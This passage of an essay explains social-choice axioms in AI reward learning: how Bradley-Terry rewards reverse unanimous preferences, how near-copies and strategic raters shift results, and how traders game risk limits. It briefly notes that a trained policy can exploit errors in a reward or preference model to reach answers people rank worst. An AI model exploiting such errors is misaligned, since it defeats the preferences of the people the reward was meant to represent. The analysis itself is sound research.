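1. Give answers A, B and C the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two-thirds of voters rank them A, B, C, and the rest rank them C, B, A. The best weights are about 0.47 for the first feature and 0 for the second.
2. Add a near-copy of each answer. A′ and B′ have slightly less of the first feature than the originals. C′ has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second.
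3. Choose the voters' own weights so that both groups prefer C′ to C. Weights of (1, 2) for the larger group and (−1, 0) for the smaller one achieve this.
4. Fit the reward again. The copies barely change the best weights, so the first feature still counts for much more than the second, and C′ scores lower than C.

| Answer | Features | Larger group's score | Smaller group's score | Fitted reward |
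|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.94 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 3.9 | −1.9 | 0.90 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.50 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairwise majority consistency fails too, because the larger group is a majority and a linear reward could produce its whole ranking. The published proof gives the larger group weights of (1, 1), which don't produce the ranking the proof needs. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out the mistake and say that the proof can be fixed and the theorem still holds.

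*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure by how disagreement limits the weights. When voters disagree, large rewards increase the loss, because every confident prediction is badly wrong about somebody. This in effect limits how large the weights can be. The two groups disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs, and most of those pairs differ much more in their features than C and C′ do. The disputed pairs therefore determine the weights almost entirely, and the one pair that everyone agrees about is ranked however those weights happen to rank it.

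The reversal is small in this example. If the base policy is equally likely to give C and C′, the trained policy gives C only about 2% more often than C′ when β is 1, but about twelve times as often when β is 100. The two answers also have nearly the same features, as the proof requires. So the theorem shows that this method can't guarantee unanimity, but it doesn't show how often reversals happen or how much harm they do.

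### Why earlier work found no such problem

In 2020 Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia found that Bradley-Terry does respect unanimity, in the sense of Pareto optimality. Their result is consistent with the 2024 paper, which Procaccia co-wrote, because the earlier work gave every answer its own reward and didn't use features. In the table above, separate rewards would let C′ rise above C without changing any other comparison, whereas with shared weights, raising C′ also changes the scores of A and B.

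Both papers show that Bradley-Terry violates pairwise majority consistency. The earlier result relied on annotators comparing some pairs more often than others, an imbalance that a developer could hope to avoid. Ge and colleagues show that the violation remains even when every pair gets the same number of comparisons.

The 2020 guarantee does not extend to reward models in general. Both papers use the same axiom and loss, but the guarantee no longer holds in the other paper because of a modelling choice that neither the axiom nor the loss specifies.

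### A rule built to satisfy the axioms

Ge and colleagues first try fitting the reward to the majority's choice on each pair instead of to individual votes. This restores pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that every linear rule that uses only majority choices violates Pareto optimality for some set of voters. Such a rule can't distinguish a unanimous preference from a bare majority, so when it can't satisfy every majority, it may override a unanimous preference.

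Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds a ranking from the top:

1. Count how many majority contests each answer wins.
2. Give first place to the answer with the most wins, among those that some set of weights could rank first without reversing a unanimous preference.
3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue to the bottom.

For the six answers above, this gives the larger group's ranking, with C′ above C. The rule satisfies both axioms and two others, which require that an answer most voters rank first comes first, and that moving the winning answer up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

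The guarantee assumes that weighted features can express every annotator's ranking. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings. It can't produce the ranking of an annotator who likes the middle answer best, and with enough such annotators there may be no ranking that the rule can return.

### Larger reward models

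Unanimity can fail even when the reward is more flexible than a linear function. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the voters linear and prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers.

Their proofs use more answers for larger models: 112 for polynomials of degree 10, and about 1.5 million for a network of width 100. Smaller examples may exist, but it makes sense that larger models need more answers. A model that can give each answer in the data any reward, independently of the others, behaves like the free rewards of the 2020 paper, so the failure needs more answers than the model can fit independently. Larger models may therefore make reversals rarer on a given set of answers, though no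 fixed size rules them out.

Hollender and Kraiczy also suggest that unanimity matters more when the voters are principles instead of people. Thousands of annotators will seldom all agree, so an axiom about unanimous preferences rarely applies to them. But some developers have a model compare answers according to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Violating the axiom then means giving the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful, which is much harder to excuse.

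### Fewer violations on real votes

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues published a practical method that adds a separate correction to each answer's linear reward and looks for the smallest total correction that makes the axioms hold. Without limits on the corrections, any ranking would be possible, so the size of the corrections measures how badly the linear model fits the votes. If the majority's choices form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break the cycle, but never drops a unanimous preference.

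The corrections exist only for answers in the data, so the reward for a new answer is just the weighted sum of its features. A second version therefore also penalizes the weights for each comparison that the weighted sum gets wrong without the corrections.

They tested both on votes collected for the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each of the 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 elections (2,000 statements) at a time and described each statement with 768 features. The table shows how often the weights alone reversed a preference.

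| Method | All majority preferences | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 |
| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 |
| Corrections and a penalty for wrong comparisons | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 |

The failure in the theorem does happen with real votes, for 2.24% of unanimous preferences, or about one in 45. The new method reduces that rate by four-fifths.

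The rest of the improvement is harder to interpret. The new methods are designed to match the majority's choice on each pair, which is what the test measures. Bradley-Terry is also fitted to the size of the majority, so it can get a 3–2 split the wrong way round when getting it right would make other predictions worse. The researchers also counted violations on the same comparisons they had used to fit the weights. A fairer test would hold back some elections and see which method better predicts those voters' preferences.

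### When majorities go round in a circle

Pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement when majorities form a cycle, as they did with options X, Y and Z in the discussion of May's theorem. A reward model still has to give each answer a number. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through a case in which two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these votes, a Bradley-Terry model would have to give each answer a reward log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the next one in the cycle. The differences around a cycle must add up to 0, but these would add up to about 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

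The part of a reward model's loss that looks avoidable can be divided into loss from answers that the features can't tell apart and loss from preferences that no single reward can express. In the example, features that can't distinguish A from C produce only the first kind, while features that distinguish all three answers produce the same total loss, but all of the second kind. Better features can therefore expose a disagreement without helping to resolve it.

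In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the first kind of loss fell and the second rose as the researchers added features. The total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. On the same comparisons, extra features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the reward doesn't have to depend on them. Any increase in the total presumably comes from how well the researchers could fit the larger models.

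It is also unclear how common cycles are. Dong and colleagues cite a theorem by Kaizhao Liu and others that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but the chance of a cycle must also depend on the number of answers and how much people's rankings vary. If annotators rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% with three annotators and rises only to about 9% with very many. Annotators who share some standards would presumably produce fewer cycles.

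### Learning a policy without a reward

Developers can avoid the problem of cycles by not fitting a reward. In Nash learning from human feedback, they train a model to predict which of any two answers people would prefer, and then treat training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and the one whose answer people would prefer wins. Developers look for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that such a policy wins at least half the time against any other policy that gives a single answer.

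With a small set of answers and no penalty for moving away from the base policy, this is an old voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. In the earlier example with five annotators, A beats both other answers, so the policy always gives A, whereas Bradley-Terry favoured B.

Nash learning also has a guarantee about average welfare. Like the ballots in May's theorem, comparisons don't show how much each person has at stake, so every rule that uses only the votes can do badly on average welfare. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Gölz and others on the ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a policy achieves in the worst case. Let η measure how reliably annotators notice differences in how much answers are worth to them. For large η, this ratio is about η/2 for Nash learning,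 which is the smallest possible, and at least about η for Bradley-Terry. If η is 20, Nash learning might achieve only about a tenth of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues also note that asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can, under some conditions, reveal much more about how strongly people feel.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the idea without further training the language model. The researchers drew 128 answers to each prompt and chose among them with either a Bradley-Terry reward or the full table of pairwise preferences. Choosing with the table had a win rate of 68%, which was 4% higher than choosing with the reward. A random answer had a win rate of 47%. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting answers by either method, and much less came from using the table instead of the reward. *A Markov Chain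 Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes another way to train on pairwise preferences, including cyclic ones, without reducing them to a reward.

### Answers that nobody compared

Most of these axioms concern a fixed set of answers that people have already ranked. But a policy can write any answer, and training pushes it towards whatever scores highest.

The six answers from the proof show that satisfying the axioms on some answers may constrain the reward very little on others. The leximax Copeland rule returns a ranking of the six, and the developer can use any weights that produce it. Weights of (1, 1.1) produce that ranking, so they satisfy both axioms for these answers. Suppose the policy then finds a new answer, D, with features (10, −6). Its reward is 10 − 6.6 = 3.4, higher than A's 3.1, so optimizing the reward leads to D. But the larger group scores D at −2 and the smaller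 group at −10, so every voter considers it the worst of the seven.

Hollender and Kraiczy extend Pareto optimality to cover this case. In their version, if every voter would welcome a change in an answer's features, the reward must rise, even if no one has compared such answers. In the example, the reward's weights must therefore be a mixture of the two groups' weights. Adding the groups' weights gives (0, 2), which scores D at −12 and A at 2.

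They prove that fitting a linear reward satisfies this stronger axiom under four main assumptions:

- Voters rank answers by weighted sums of the same fixed features.
- At least two voters have weights that point in different directions.
- The comparisons cover every direction in the space of features equally.
- The two answers in a comparison always differ by the same overall amount.

The proof works because such data have no favoured direction. For weights of a given size, each voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between the reward's weights and the voter's. If the reward got a unanimous preference wrong, turning its weights towards that preference would reduce the angle to every voter's weights, and so lower every voter's contribution to the loss. The original weights therefore couldn't have minimised the loss.

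Developers can satisfy the last assumption by rescaling each comparison. Equal coverage is much harder to achieve because the answers come from a language model that tends to write similar things, and there may be hundreds of features. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough. They also show that equal coverage alone isn't enough if the sizes of the differences vary.

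Pairwise majority consistency still fails with these ideal data, but that may not matter much, because a developer might reasonably prefer a compromise between voters. If 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first group completely, and to switch to the second group if a few people change their minds.

The other 2026 results offer less protection for new answers. The method of Nasipuri and colleagues can score them, but its guarantees depend on corrections that new answers don't have. Nash learning's guarantee covers every policy, and therefore every answer, but only if the developer knows which of any two answers people would prefer. In practice, a trained model estimates these preferences, and a policy can exploit its errors much as it can exploit a reward model's.

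Even a reward that ranks every possible answer correctly doesn't guarantee that the policy respects unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone prefers Y to Z, and Y's reward is 0.5 higher, but the base policy gives Z nine times as often as Y. With β at 1, the trained policy still gives Z about 5.5 times as often. Raising β would fix this, but it would also increase the effect of any errors in the reward. Halpern and colleagues describe the behaviour of the final policy as one of the two things that set alignment apart from ordinary voting problems. The other is the need to generalize to new answers, prompts and people.

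None of these papers identifies a deployed system whose developers chose its reward model or training method because of these axioms. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Developers have adopted majority-vote labels, the closest thing to a deployed alternative, but they did so to remove noise. So the axioms meet only part of the test for "constrained". They show what is wrong with a widely used design, but no developer is on record as having abandoned it for that reason.

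## Duplicate answers and strategic raters

The axioms for reward models take the answers and votes as given, but somebody writes the answers, and the voters may care about the result. Adding a near-copy of an answer or misreporting a preference can change which answer wins, even if the rule counts every vote correctly.

### How a copy changes the winner

Suppose three of five voters prefer answer A to answer B. The Borda count, which Bradley-Terry reward models imitate, gives an answer one point on each ballot for every answer ranked below it, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Now add B2, a slightly worse copy of B that all five voters rank just below B.

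| Ballots | A | B | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters: A, B, B2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two voters: B, B2, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B's supporters rank B two places above A, while A's supporters rank A only one place above B. These are the rankings of the five annotators in the previous section, with B2 in place of C. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to A and B alone would put A ahead by 0.41, but with B2 in the data it puts B ahead by 0.31.

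Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a question tend to be near-copies of a few substantive replies, which it paraphrases, reorders or pads. The number of versions of each reply in a dataset therefore depends on how developers sampled and filtered the answers, as well as on what people want. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find. Near-copies also matter for other axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the example in which a reward model reverses a unanimous preference relies on them.

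### An axiom against copies

In voting theory, candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them, and a rule is independent of clones if adding one never changes whether a candidate outside the group wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this idea to reward models. They measure how close two answers are, for example by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the texts). A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one

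- changes no existing answer's reward by more than δ, and
- gives the new answer a reward within δ of the original's.

The axiom applies only when the data match the true share of people who prefer each answer. Otherwise, the extra comparisons from a duplicate answer may contain real information.

Procaccia and colleagues also assume that nearby answers have nearly the same value to each person, so people choose between near-copies almost at random. In the example above, every voter preferred B to B2. If they had split evenly between the two, A would have stayed ahead, winning an average of 60% of its comparisons, compared with 45% for B. The proof that Bradley-Terry violates the axiom therefore starts with three answers.

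An experiment in the same paper applies this example to descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. Of the annotators, 40% prefer romance, then art, then food; 30% prefer food, then romance, then art; and 30% prefer art, then food, then romance. The table uses the win rates from the proof to show what happens when someone adds a copy of the food answer.

| Answer | How many prefer it to the others | Average win rate | Average after the copy |
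|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 64% (over art), 45% (over food) | 54.5% | 51.4% |
| Art | 36% (over romance), 64% (over food) | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Food | 55% (over romance), 36% (over art) | 45.5% | 47.0% |

Adding a copy of the food answer moves art into first place. Most annotators prefer art to food, so the copy gives art another comparison it usually wins and romance another in which it does poorly.

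### Giving copies less weight

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each answer a weight, which is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. Suppose romance, art and food each start with a weight of a third. The copy takes half of food's weight, so the two food answers together count as much as the original did alone, and romance stays first.

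They illustrate the weights with answers as points in a square whose sides have length 1:

| Answer | Weight | Weight after adding (0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

Most of the new answer's weight comes from its neighbour at (1, 1). Together the two have a weight of 0.42, a little more than the neighbour had alone. A closer copy would have reduced the other answers' weights less. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss satisfies their axiom.

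In the Paris experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played the annotators. One dataset had 1,000 comparisons of the three topics, and another had 1,000 comparisons that also included "restaurants", a near-copy of food. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset, and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted loss, the average rewards were roughly the same in both. So the failure can happen with real text, but the experiment used one question and annotator tastes chosen to produce the failure. The paper doesn't claim to show how common the problem is.

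The guarantee also depends on the measure of distance. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" may have similar embeddings, although one could kill the patient. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that nearby answers have similar value. Halpern and colleagues observe that designers must now specify which answers count as close instead of detecting duplicates.

Someone who wants to influence the result could write unusual answers instead of copies. A poem about restaurants might be far enough from the other food answers to get a large weight of its own, and art might then win again. The axiom doesn't apply to the poem, because the poem isn't a close copy.

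Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without fitting a reward, only partly solves the problem of duplicates. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, exact copies don't affect it, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and the policy gives each a third of the time. If someone adds a near-copy of C that 51% of people prefer to C, and that does equally well against A and B, C's probability falls from a third to zero and the copy gets that third. This is harmless if the two answers really are interchangeable.

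### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Voters can also change the result by lying. In the Borda example, A's supporters have a reason to rank B2 above B. If one of them does, B loses a point and ties with A at 6. If two do, A wins by 6 points to 5. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result that annotators can have a similar incentive to misreport their preferences when a reward model aggregates them as Borda does.

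A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the other voters do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a strategyproof voting rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite, if it meets three conditions:

- It always picks a single winner, without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
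- Voters may rank the options in any order.

The theorem applies only when more than two options can win, so it doesn't cover majority rule between two options. There, voting for the option you like less can't help the one you like more.

Limiting which rankings voters can have can also make it possible to prevent strategic reports. Suppose three raters want answers of 50, 100 and 400 words, and each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. Averaging their honest reports gives 183 words, but the third rater can get exactly 400 by claiming to want 1,050. The median is 100 words, and the third rater can't raise it by asking for more.

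Allowing chance helps only to a limited degree. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of rules that count only one voter's ballot and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options.

The theorem shows that some voter could gain by lying in some situation, but not how often such situations arise or whether the voter would know enough about the other votes to exploit them. An annotator who will never use the model has little reason to lie, while a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products has much more.

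### The price of honest reports

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to reward learning. In their model, each of k raters values answers by a weighted sum of known features and compares n pairs of answers. Honest raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with their true weights, and strategic raters choose as if they had different weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, consistent choices imply strong preferences, so raters can exaggerate their preferences by choosing consistently.

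One of their examples has two raters and two answers. Answer A has half a unit of each of two features, and answer B has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
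| Value that rater 1 claims | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false claim | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, a method that maximizes the total picks A. Rater 1 does better by pretending to dislike the second feature, which makes the method pick B.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples like this to show that two published methods for learning from diverse raters aren't strategyproof. With one of them, a single liar can reduce welfare from nearly the maximum to nearly zero by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but happens to come with the answer the liar wants.

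They then prove that every strategyproof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose ten raters have ten different favourite answers, each worth 1 to one rater and nothing to the others, and all ten value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but a dictator, whether fixed or drawn at random, picks a favourite worth 1. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers does no better when there are many possible compromises, because those two answers usually won't include the right one.

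Their own method avoids this problem by assuming that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently. It estimates every rater's weights, takes the median for each feature, and allows for errors in the estimates by planning for the worst case. Suppose three raters give humour weights of −1, 2 and 3. The median is 2, so the policy uses as much humour as possible. If the first rater claimed a weight of −100 instead, the average would become negative but the median would still be 2.

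Because of estimation errors, raters may still gain slightly from lying, but their maximum gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. With a hundred times as many comparisons, it falls to about a tenth. The assumption about features is harder to satisfy because, for example, more detailed answers tend to be longer.

According to the paper, the method also approaches the best possible welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike humour, with a weight of −1, and 40% love it, with a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so humour increases total welfare, but the median is −1, so the method removes it. Adding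 more raters with the same mix of tastes wouldn't change this. The median is hard to manipulate because it doesn't depend on how far the other opinions are from it, but this is also why it can miss what would be best overall.

### When the model chooses between two answers

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a different solution. In its model, the deployed system always chooses between two given answers. Raters say which answer they prefer, and the system picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which is the same as letting a randomly drawn rater decide each question. This rule is strategyproof and follows the raters' shared preference when they all agree. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single trained model can give every rater the same expected welfare as this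 rule, exactly or as closely as one likes.

The rule ignores how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, so the best possible welfare can exceed what the rule achieves by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose 99 raters prefer A to B by 0.01 each and one prefers B to A by 10. The rule picks A 99% of the time, although B is better by 9.01 in total, so it does worse on average than a coin toss.

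They also show that standard reward learning comes close to this rule if the model faces the same questions after training as in the training data. Raters can then gain by always choosing the answer they prefer, even in close cases where the Bradley-Terry model predicts they would sometimes choose the other. If every rater does this, none can gain by misreporting in a different way.

This is consistent with the Borda example, in which A's supporters gained by lying about B and B2. Even with the same training data, whether voters can gain by lying depends on how developers use the reward. If a system chooses between B and B2 in proportion to the votes, A's supporters have no reason to lie about that pair. If developers instead push the policy towards whichever of many answers has the highest reward, A's supporters can help A by lowering B's reward.

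Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how several rules would perform on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In all four datasets, the strategyproof rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because extreme cases like the one with 99 mild preferences didn't arise. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data did worse than they would have with a coin toss, but this also happened under the rule that maximizes total welfare.

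These results suggest that the loss from strategyproofness may be much smaller in practice than the worst case implies. They don't show how much lying strategyproofness would prevent, because the annotators had no reason to manipulate rules that the researchers applied only afterwards. The calculations also assume that weighted features describe people's preferences accurately.

### Paying for the same data twice

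Paying raters is another option, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules with payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that can make honest opinions profitable even when nobody can check them immediately. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and research on paying for data shows that payment rules can also have loopholes.

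Suppose several sellers provide data for a model and a marketplace has to divide the model's value among them. The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, pays each seller the average amount that their data would add, taken over every order in which the sellers could arrive. It is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the whole value.
- Symmetry: sellers whose data contribute equally get equal payments.
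- Null player: data that never add anything earn nothing.
- Linearity: if the value is the sum of two parts, each payment is the sum of what the seller would get for each part.

*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes two sellers, A and B, with identical datasets. Whoever arrives first adds all the value, so each gets half. If A lists the dataset a second time, each of the three listings comes first a third of the time, and A gets two-thirds. If A had nine listings, it would get 90%. The model is no better than before, and every axiom still holds, because the axioms treat each listing as a separate seller.

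*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) prevents this by giving up efficiency. Its Robust Shapley value keeps the other three axioms but may pay out less than the whole value. Some such sacrifice is unavoidable. If A may get no more than half for two identical listings, symmetry limits each listing, and B, to a quarter, so at least a quarter of the value goes unpaid. A no longer profits from the copy but can still use it to halve B's income.

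*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) keeps the Shapley value but changes the measure of value. In its test, an honest party had images of the digits 0 and 8, while another party had images of 2 and 8 and added up to four copies of its dataset. When the measure was the model's accuracy, the copier's combined share rose with each copy and the honest party's fell. With the new measure, the two shares stayed equal. All four axioms hold for the new measure, but the payments no longer divide the model's accuracy, so designers have to justify the new measure separately.

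The requirement that copying must not be profitable meets the test for "constrained". The Shapley value was a serious option for paying sellers, but researchers changed the scheme because it rewarded copying.

Once somebody has identified a manipulation, designers can often exclude it with an axiom, but they usually have to weaken or drop other axioms, and the new axiom may not cover the next manipulation. The median rule, for example, stops a rater from gaining by lying about humour, but the rater with a weight of −1 could open two more accounts, making the weights −1, −1, −1, 2 and 3 and the median −1. Designers could add an axiom that extra accounts must never help a rater, but it would be very restrictive, as it would be for the extra ballots in the discussion of May's theorem. If accounts are free and there are two options, even the best neutral rule has to toss a coin whenever the voters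 disagree.

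## Axioms for measuring risk

Banks usually pay traders for profits and limit the risk they may take, so traders have reason to seek positions that earn a lot while appearing safe. This makes finance a good place to see what happens when people optimize against a measure defended with axioms. Mathematicians proposed axioms for measuring risk in the 1990s, and regulators later adopted a measure that satisfies them. Further work then showed how a trader could stay within a limit on that measure while taking ever larger risks.

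### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount such that the chance of losing more is at most 5%. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. AI researchers usually call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

Suppose two bonds are independent, and each has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing.

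| | Chance of any loss | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 4% | 0 | (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80 |
| Both bonds | 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% | 100 | (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5 = 103.2 |

Each bond alone has a value at risk of 0 because its chance of a loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one of the two loses money is above 5%, so the pair has a value at risk of 100, which is more than the sum of the separate values. Expected shortfall is more sensible here because it is 103.2 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 80 for each bond.

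A second fault of value at risk is that it ignores how bad the worst cases are. If each bond could lose a million instead of 100, the value at risk of one bond would still be 0.

### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, call a measure coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if one position does at least as well as another whatever happens, it is no riskier.
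- Translation invariance: adding an amount of cash to a position lowers its risk by that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying a position by some factor multiplies its risk by the same factor.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Expected shortfall satisfies all four axioms. Value at risk violates subadditivity, as in the bond example. If a bank had to hold capital equal to its value at risk, it could put each bond in a separate subsidiary and hold no capital. Artzner and colleagues gave this kind of incentive as one reason for the subadditivity axiom.

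The axioms allow a family of measures. With finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure is the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions, and the designer chooses the set. For expected shortfall at the 95% level, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it is. A 4% chance of losing 100 can therefore become an 80% chance, which gives the 80 in the table.

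### Why regulators changed their measure

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall in May 2012. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) presents the change as a sign of the axioms' influence. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) says the Committee endorsed expected shortfall partly because it is coherent.

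The Basel Committee gave a different reason. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) describes expected shortfall as a measure that "better captures 'tail risk'", which refers to the second fault above, not the failure of subadditivity. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024) quotes a longer explanation from the same consultation, which also concerns the size of rare losses. The proposals also included constraints on diversification in banks' own models, which would be strange if the main complaint had been that value at risk gives diversification too little credit.

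The axioms probably still helped, because more than a decade of research on coherence had made expected shortfall a natural replacement. But this case only partly meets the test for "constrained". Banks were using value at risk, which breaks an axiom, and regulators moved away from it, though the main reason they gave was not the broken axiom.

### How a position can have negative risk

A trader who loses a fortune for a bank personally loses at most a job and a reputation. Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, model an extreme case, a trader who values each dollar of profit equally and doesn't care about losses. They ask when a limit on measured risk would reduce what this trader can expect to gain.

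For example, suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a market crash next month, and insurance that pays 100 in a crash sells for 3. The price is 30 times the average payout of 0.1. A trader sells one contract and keeps the 3 in cash. The position costs nothing, gains 3 if there is no crash, and loses 97 if there is one. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 0.1% with a crash and another 4.9% without one, so the expected shortfall at the 95% level is

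(0.1 × 97 − 4.9 × 3)/5 = −1.

A negative value means that adding the position to the trader's other holdings never raises their measured risk, and the effect grows with the number of contracts:

| Contracts sold | Gain without a crash | Loss in a crash | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97 | −1 |
| 100 | 300 | 9,700 | −100 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 970,000 | −10,000 |

The trader can sell any number of insurance contracts without reaching a limit on expected shortfall, and each sale leaves more room under the limit for other risks.

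Armstrong and Brigo define a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ is the risk measure, as a position with a price of zero or less, a measured risk of zero or less, and some chance of a gain. They prove that a limit on a coherent risk measure fails to constrain this trader if and only if the market contains a ρ-arbitrage.

One direction of the proof works by scaling the position up. Suppose the trader already holds Y and adds λ units of a ρ-arbitrage X. Then

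ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + ρ(λX) = ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).

The first step uses subadditivity, the second uses positive homogeneity, and the third holds because ρ(X) is zero or less. By the same argument, the cost doesn't rise either. But the trader's expected gain grows without limit as λ increases, because X sometimes makes money and the trader ignores the times when it doesn't.

For the other direction, suppose a limit of 10,000 doesn't constrain the trader. Some position must then meet the limit, pay the trader 10,000 at the start, and still have a chance of ending in profit. If the trader holds the 10,000 as cash, translation invariance lowers the measured risk to zero or less. If we ignore interest, the position and the cash together cost nothing, so they form a ρ-arbitrage.

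### Which axiom is at fault

Armstrong and Brigo blame positive homogeneity, because it keeps an acceptable position acceptable at any size. The problem extends beyond expected shortfall. In *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, Herdegen and Khan (2022) report that a positively homogeneous measure that also satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance cannot rule out ρ-arbitrage in every market unless it is as strict as judging each position by its worst possible outcome. A bank that judged positions this way could hardly trade.

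Translation invariance also plays a part. In the example, the gains of 3 in 4.9% of cases more than cancel the loss of 97 in the other 0.1%. *Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011) objects to this offsetting for an exchange that guarantees its members' trades, because the exchange is exposed to a member's losses but doesn't share in the gains. Translation invariance forces a coherent measure to count both. If expected shortfall counted only losses, each insurance contract would have a risk of 0.1 × 97/5 = 1.94, and a limit of 10,000 would stop the trader at about 5,150 contracts.

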